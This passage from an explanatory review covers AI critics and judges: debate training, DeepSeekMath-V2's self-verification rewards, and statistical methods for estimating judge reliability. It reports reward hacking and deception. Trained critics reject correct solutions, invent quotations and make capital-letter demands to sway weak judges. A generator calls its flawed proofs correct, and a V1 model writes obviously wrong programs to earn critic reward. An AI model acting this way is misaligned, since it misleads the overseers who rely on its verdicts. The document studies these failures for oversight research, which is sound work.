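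Despite the limits, the critic learned to argue against correct solutions. One version of its prompt told it to confirm when a solution was correct, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct, and by the end of training it rarely confirmed that one was. Some critiques identified steps that the generator had actually skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem or made demands in capital letters.

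Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this behaviour to some extent. Their critic's job is to attack each solution as hard as it can, and after training they discard the critic and keep only the generator's first answer. This is reasonable if the aim is a better generator, but such a critic is unsuitable for advising people on whether a solution is correct, because it argues against correct solutions too.

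The problem got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations or claimed that the generator had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the generator reply to the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge, although the replies were also full of emphasis and accusations.

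In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the generator frozen and used the true answers to train a critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward instead depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

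Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less reassuring result. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on an easier set of competition problems, with a weaker model as judge. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to criticize them harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge rejected more of the correct ones. Accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because training still rewards the generator for being correct as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

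Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind's generator had more to learn, both as a solver and as a critic. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiments also differed in their models and training methods. The word limits may matter just as much, because DeepMind's critic also came to dominate the game when there were no limits.

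It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested debate by selecting among solutions, without training, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write both the solutions and the critiques. On programming problems, picking the solution that a weaker judge liked best increased the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Showing the judge a critique of each solution removed this effect, and choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made no measurable difference. But in DeepMind's early tests, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. Selection treats each question separately, so it cannot teach the generator a trick that works on all of them. A fixed critic may therefore be enough for selection but not for a long training run.

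### Improving the critic as the generator improves

Another approach is to keep retraining the critic on the generator's latest answers. Gao and colleagues noted that developers already did this with reward models by collecting new human judgments, and Gao's formula predicts that it would reduce the damage from over-optimisation. But expert judgments of difficult proofs are slow and expensive to collect. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, released in November 2025, replaced most of them with a second check on the critic's work.

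Shao and colleagues had trained their critic to match experts' scores, which ran from 0 to 1, and to satisfy a second model, the meta-verifier, that its critiques were sound. They then used the critic's scores to train a generator. The generator also had to assess its own proof, because without this training it tended to call its proofs correct even when the critic easily found flaws. Its reward was

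$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

where R<sub>proof</sub> is the critic's score for the proof. R<sub>assessment</sub> is high only if the generator's score for itself matches the critic's score and the meta-verifier finds the assessment sound. A generator that writes a fatally flawed proof and admits it accurately earns 0.24. If it claims that the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Admitting a flaw therefore pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays best.

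As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues labelled its new proofs automatically and used them to retrain the critic:

1. The critic analyses each proof many times.
2. Several further checks examine every analysis that reports a flaw, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real flaw, it gets a 1.
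4. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

This works because confirming a stated flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

The label most open to error is 1, which marks a proof as correct. Running many analyses can catch a flaw that the critic detects only occasionally, but not one that it never detects. The second check doesn't help here, because it only catches flaws that the critic invented. The system will therefore label the flawed proof correct and train the next critic to accept others like it. The generator's reward also favours proofs whose flaws the critic misses.

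Human grading provides the best evidence that this did not ruin the system. For the hardest problems, the final model kept a pool of proofs, analysed each 64 times and revised them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem. The model fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses, and for the other problems it usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

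On IMO-ProofBench, also graded by experts, the model scored 99.0% on the basic problems and 61.9% on the advanced ones. The Decoder lists 65.7% on the advanced problems for Google's Gemini Deep Think. These results reflect the whole system and a great deal of computation, so they don't show how much the second check contributed. Shao and colleagues also compared the model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but their own critic did the grading. This evidence is weaker because they had trained the generator to satisfy that critic.

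Training a generator and critic together can also fail in the opposite way, when the generator makes the critic's job too easy. In *V1*, one model learned both to write programs and to judge them. It could earn a high reward as a critic by writing obviously wrong programs and giving them low scores. To prevent this, *V1* trained the critic only on pairs that contained at least one correct program.

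### What each method still needs from ground truth

None of these methods removes the need for ground truth, but they use it at different points.

| Method | To compute the reward | To tune or check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge alone | None | Known answers, to see when accuracy starts to fall |
| DeepMind's debate training | None | Known answers, to measure accuracy and detect hacking |
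| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Experts' scores for proofs and critiques in the early rounds | Experts' checks on the automatic labels and final proofs |
| *V1* | Tests for every training problem | Tests for new problems |

The empty cells for debate are slightly misleading. The researchers learned that the critic needed a word limit because they saw accuracy collapse without one. On a task with no known answers, they would have seen only that the critic was winning. A sample of known answers is also needed to check the condition that Elasky and colleagues identified, that the critic recognises correct answers better than the judge does alone. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest replacing ground truth with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. That judge could miss the same errors as the one used in training.

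*DeepSeekMath-V2* needs experts at the start and again whenever the generator may be producing errors that the critic misses. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later proof critic that depends on experts more directly. During training, a second model rewards each critique for agreeing with expert ground truth, so a critique that misses a flaw the experts found cannot get full reward. This critic outperformed GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs when it checked each proof eight separate times and accepted it only if every check did.

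Yue and Vance also trained a model without labels or a critic, rewarding it for giving the answer that most of its own earlier attempts agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" when they disagreed. On new questions this worked about as well as training with the answer key, and the model kept about nine in ten of the capitals that a strict judge had taught it to refuse. The method taught the model when to rely on its answers, but it cannot correct a mistake that most attempts share. It also needs short answers that a program can compare, so it would not work for proofs.

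## How can a critic's reliability be measured when answers are unknown?

Measuring how often a critic is right requires known answers, but people mostly use critics when they don't have them. The critic's own verdicts can't replace those answers. Suppose three critics judge 100 proofs and all accept the same 70. The critics may have made no mistakes, or only 40 of the accepted proofs may be correct and all three critics missed the flaws in the other 30. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can distinguish the two.

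Measuring a critic's reliability requires some information about correctness from outside the critic. Experts can label a small sample of solutions, researchers can plant errors or test the critic on other problems with known answers, and some solutions may later prove right or wrong. Each of these methods covers either a few of the solutions of interest or different solutions.

### Correcting a pass rate

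The most direct method is to have experts label a sample of candidates and count the critic's two kinds of error. Those error rates can then correct the critic's verdicts on the rest. If θ is the true share of correct candidates, the critic's pass rate p (the share it accepts) is

$$p = \theta\,\text{TPR} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{TNR})$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+\text{TNR}-1}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1}$$

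Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. The judges in Iyengar's experiment on competition problems had a TPR of 0.931 and a TNR of 0.493. If a critic with those rates passes 70% of a new batch, then

$$\theta = \frac{0.70+0.493-1}{0.931+0.493-1} = \frac{0.193}{0.424} \approx 0.455$$

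In a batch of 1,000 answers, 455 are correct. The critic accepts 424 of these and 276 of the 545 wrong ones.

This critic's pass rate overstates the accuracy of any generator that is right less than 88% of the time. Above 88%, the pass rate understates accuracy because the critic rejects more correct answers than it accepts wrong ones. The pass rate should fall between the FPR (50.7%) and the TPR (93.1%). If the critic passed 40% of a large batch, the formula would return a negative number, a clear sign that the measured rates don't apply to that batch.

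The estimate is less precise than it looks. Its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{(1-\theta)^2\,\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{m_0}+\dfrac{\theta^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1)^2}$$

where n is the number of candidates in the new batch, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of wrong and correct candidates that experts labelled. Running the critic on more candidates shrinks only the first term. With 1,000 new answers and 100 labels of each kind, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval from about 30% to 61%. Roughly two thirds of the variance comes from the TNR, so labelling more wrong answers would help most.

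Experts could instead label 200 random answers from the new batch and ignore the critic. That interval would extend about 7 points either side of the estimate, making it less than half as wide. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the critic is worth including. If it is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, and there are unlimited unlabelled answers, the critic must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbots met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

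For a weak critic, then, the correction is worthwhile mainly when the labels already exist, perhaps from an earlier generator, but its main assumption is also most doubtful in that case.

### When the generator changes

The formula allows the share of correct answers to differ between the labelled sample and the new batch, but it assumes that the TPR and TNR stay the same. These rates will change if a new generator makes mistakes that are harder to detect, or if training has taught it to produce answers the critic accepts.

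Suppose a new generator is also right 45.5% of the time, but the critic accepts 65% of its wrong answers, up from 50.7% for the old generator. The pass rate rises from 70% to 78%. Correcting it with the old rates gives 64%, an apparent improvement of 18 points when accuracy hasn't changed. The correction makes this comparison worse, because the uncorrected pass rates differ by only 8 points and dividing by a number as small as 0.424 magnifies that difference.

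Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a critic's TPR and TNR can differ widely between generators. The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In mathematics the two values were 0.67 and 0.64. Using one model's rates to correct both models' biology scores could rank the two models in the wrong order, with an interval that appeared to rule out the correct order. Fiedler recommends measuring the rates separately for each generator before sharing them, which uses some of the labels that sharing would have saved.

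A merge conflict occurs when two people have changed the same code in incompatible ways. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) calibrated Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a critic on 292 human-labelled resolutions by existing merge tools. The critic accepted none of the 111 bad resolutions and rejected 64 of the 181 acceptable ones. The paper then used it to grade language models' resolutions and treated the results as lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if the critic also catches language models' mistakes, which may look more plausible than a merge tool's.

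The critic can also change. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), moving to a newer version of the same model shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays at intervals caught four of five such shifts. Recalibrating with 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that recalibration could remove. Repeated calls made the scores more stable but no more accurate.

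When a critic's TPR and FPR aren't known exactly, a range for the share of correct answers reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If the TPR is between 0.90 and 0.95 and the FPR is between 0.40 and 0.60, a pass rate of 70% means that between 29% and 60% of answers are correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, including the critic's TPR and FPR in the estimation itself.

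### Borrowing problems that have answers

Researchers can also test a critic on other problems and hope that the result carries over. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench has experts' preferences between chat answers, RewardBench has pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and JudgeBench tests judges on correctness.

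They compared raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts kept their overall proportions but were otherwise unrelated. The critic that accepts 60 of 75 correct candidates and 10 of 25 wrong ones has an accuracy of 75%, so p<sub>o</sub> is 0.75. It accepts 70% of all candidates, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60, and kappa is 0.15/0.40, or about 0.38. A critic that accepts everything has a kappa of 0.

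On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its raw agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance can explain only a small part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With three possible labels ("A", "B" and "tie"), they estimate chance agreement at about one third, and at that level 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from how the judges handled ties.

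The ranking of judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on *JudgeBench*, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. (The abstract gives the largest move as 14 places, but a table of ranks shows 15.) Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks. Part of this movement is noise, because all 21 kappas on MT-Bench fell between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. On *JudgeBench* they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The MT-Bench ranking would therefore be little help in choosing a critic of correctness.

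GPT-4o wrote the *JudgeBench* answers in 2024, so Claude Opus 4.6's kappa of 0.88 shows that it can spot GPT-4o's mistakes. It may be less reliable at spotting the different mistakes that a 2026 generator makes.

Repeatability can be measured without knowing the answers, but it doesn't establish accuracy, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. But when it saw each pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would choose each position 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability and chose its favoured position about 63% of the time.

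Norman and colleagues obtained these figures in a setting that favours speed, with built-in reasoning switched off or restricted in the models that have it. Critics that reason at length may do better.

### Testing with the answer key in view

A test can also mislead if it gives the critic a reference answer that the critic will not have in actual use. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, compared judges with and without a reference answer in three languages. Without one, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changed verdicts generally matched those of human annotators on a subset of the answers.

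Stronger critics can err in the other direction. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested three models on numerical questions about perovskite solar cell research. The published rates imply that about 20% of the answers were correct.

| Critic | Reference shown | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
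| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 97.7% | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 69.3% | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 83.4% | 10.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 58.9% | 45.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 92.7% | 17.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77.6% | 58.0% | 62.1% |

Without the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected nearly a third of the correct answers. Many of the questions asked for statistics about a body of data that the model could not check. The pass rate it assigned was still close to the true rate, because it wrongly accepted nearly as many answers as it wrongly rejected. A plausible pass rate is therefore poor evidence that a critic can judge individual answers.

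Qwen3-8B's pass rate was three times the true rate. The correction formula brings it back to about 21%, but this match is guaranteed because the error rates were measured on the same answers. With a critic this weak, small changes in the error rates can shift the corrected figure considerably. If a separate sample had put the false positive rate at 56% instead of 58%, the corrected figure would have been 28%.

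A reference is also an imperfect standard. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving the judge a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on tasks with one right answer, but hurt on tasks where the reference was only one of many acceptable outputs. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that relied on references wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted 5, mostly because the references were incomplete. Some references are wrong, including several in MT-Bench that *No Free Labels* discusses, and a critic that disagrees with them will look less reliable than it is.

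### Planting errors

Deliberately adding errors to valid solutions produces wrong candidates without an expert having to find the flaws. *LLM4VV* (2024) added errors to valid test files for compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run. It then recorded whether a model more often passed invalid files or failed valid ones.

Planted errors, like those in the olympiad proofs, may be easier or harder to see than a generator's own errors. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) shows how much the difficulty can vary. It compared seven judges on test material written by GPT-4o and on new material for the same items written by a Claude model. The judges scored 17.8 points lower on average on Claude's material, and up to 40 points lower for one kind of error, although GPT-4o had rated the two sets as equally subtle.

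An error of that size would badly distort a corrected pass rate. In the earlier example, overestimating the TNR by 18 points would raise the estimate from 45.5% to 62%. The judges' ranking mostly stayed the same, however, so planted errors are more useful for choosing between critics than for estimating how often one is wrong. They can also expose a judge's specific weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge overall, was the worst at noticing omissions, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest overall, tied for best.

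### What critics' agreement can show

Disagreement between two critics sets a lower limit on their combined error rates, even without labels. If they give opposite verdicts on 20% of candidates, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. Agreement sets no upper limit, because both critics may be wrong about the same candidates.

Judges often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 290 items on which all nine of its judges were right and 51 on which all nine were wrong. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a cheaper kind of judge made on medical cases. Three language models repeated its wrong verdict 56% of the time, twice the 28% expected if errors were independent.

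Frontier models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on one benchmark, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Their three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker open models to a panel of frontier models gave more independent information, but the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of these three alone.

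Some researchers use the consensus among judges as the standard. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) scores each judge by how far its score is from the average of the other judges' scores. With five judges, including the judge's own score in the average would shrink any measured deviation by a fifth. But a judge that detects an error the other four miss will appear biased.

### Estimating reliability without labels

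More complex statistical methods are designed to separate the candidates' quality from the critics' behaviour. Weaver does this by assuming that the critics' errors are independent of one another.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the properties of exam questions together. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to a critic's ratings. The probability that the critic gives candidate j a score of at least k is

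$$P(\text{score}_j \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(q_j-\beta_k)}}$$

where q<sub>j</sub> is the candidate's hidden quality, α is how sharply the critic separates good from bad, and β<sub>k</sub> is the quality needed for score k. They give the critic several versions of one prompt, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms, and fit α and β separately for each version. If trivial edits change how consistently the scores track q, the critic is unreliable. In judging the relevance of summaries, GPT-4o passed this test and Gemini 2.5 did not.

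This first stage needs no human scores, but it assumes that q is the quality people care about. If a critic consistently rewards confident prose, q will measure confidence and the critic will still pass. Choi and colleagues therefore add a second stage that compares the critic with people, which requires human labels.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* estimates the quality of several generators and the reliability of several judges from pairwise comparisons. In a model of this kind, judge k prefers generator a to generator b with probability

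$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_a-s_b)}}$$

where s is a generator's quality and γ<sub>k</sub> is the judge's power to discriminate. Judges with a higher γ count for more. The method matched human preferences better than counting every judge equally. It works if judges' departures from a common scale of quality are mostly independent noise. If most of them share a taste for long answers, the model will take length for quality, give those judges the highest γ and treat an accurate dissenter as noisy. It also ranks generators, so it can't certify any single answer.

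Conformal prediction can guarantee that a range of scores contains the human score with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, but it needs items that people have already scored to work out how wide the range must be. The guarantee holds on average over new items that resemble the scored ones, so it can fail if the generator changes. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar tried this with summaries rated from 1 to 5. The average range contained three of the five scores for relevance and nearly all of them (4.9) for fluency and consistency.

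Gupta and Kumar also ran a check that needs no labels, looking for cases where a judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles made up at most about 4% of comparisons on average, but between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one. A cycle shows that something is wrong with the judge's preferences for that document, but preferences without cycles can be consistent and still wrong.

### Waiting for outcomes

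Sometimes the answer becomes known later, when a program fails in use or another mathematician finds a gap in a proof. These outcomes concern the generator's real work, unlike planted errors and borrowed problems. But they arrive late, perhaps after a new generator has replaced the old one, and mostly for candidates that the critic accepted, since people rarely run programs they have rejected.

Checking only the candidates a critic accepts measures its precision but not its true positive rate (TPR), which also depends on how many correct candidates it rejects. Suppose a critic accepts 100 of 1,000 candidates, and 80 of those prove correct. Its TPR is 82% if 2% of the 900 rejected candidates were also correct, but 47% if 10% were. The evaluation of Aletheia on Erdős problems also left the TPR unknown.

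Experts can reduce the uncertainty by labelling a random sample of the rejected candidates, but correct ones may be so rare that a small sample misses them. If a sample of 50 contains no correct candidates, up to about 6% of all rejected candidates could still be correct, and the critic's true positive rate (TPR) could be anywhere from about 60% to 100%.
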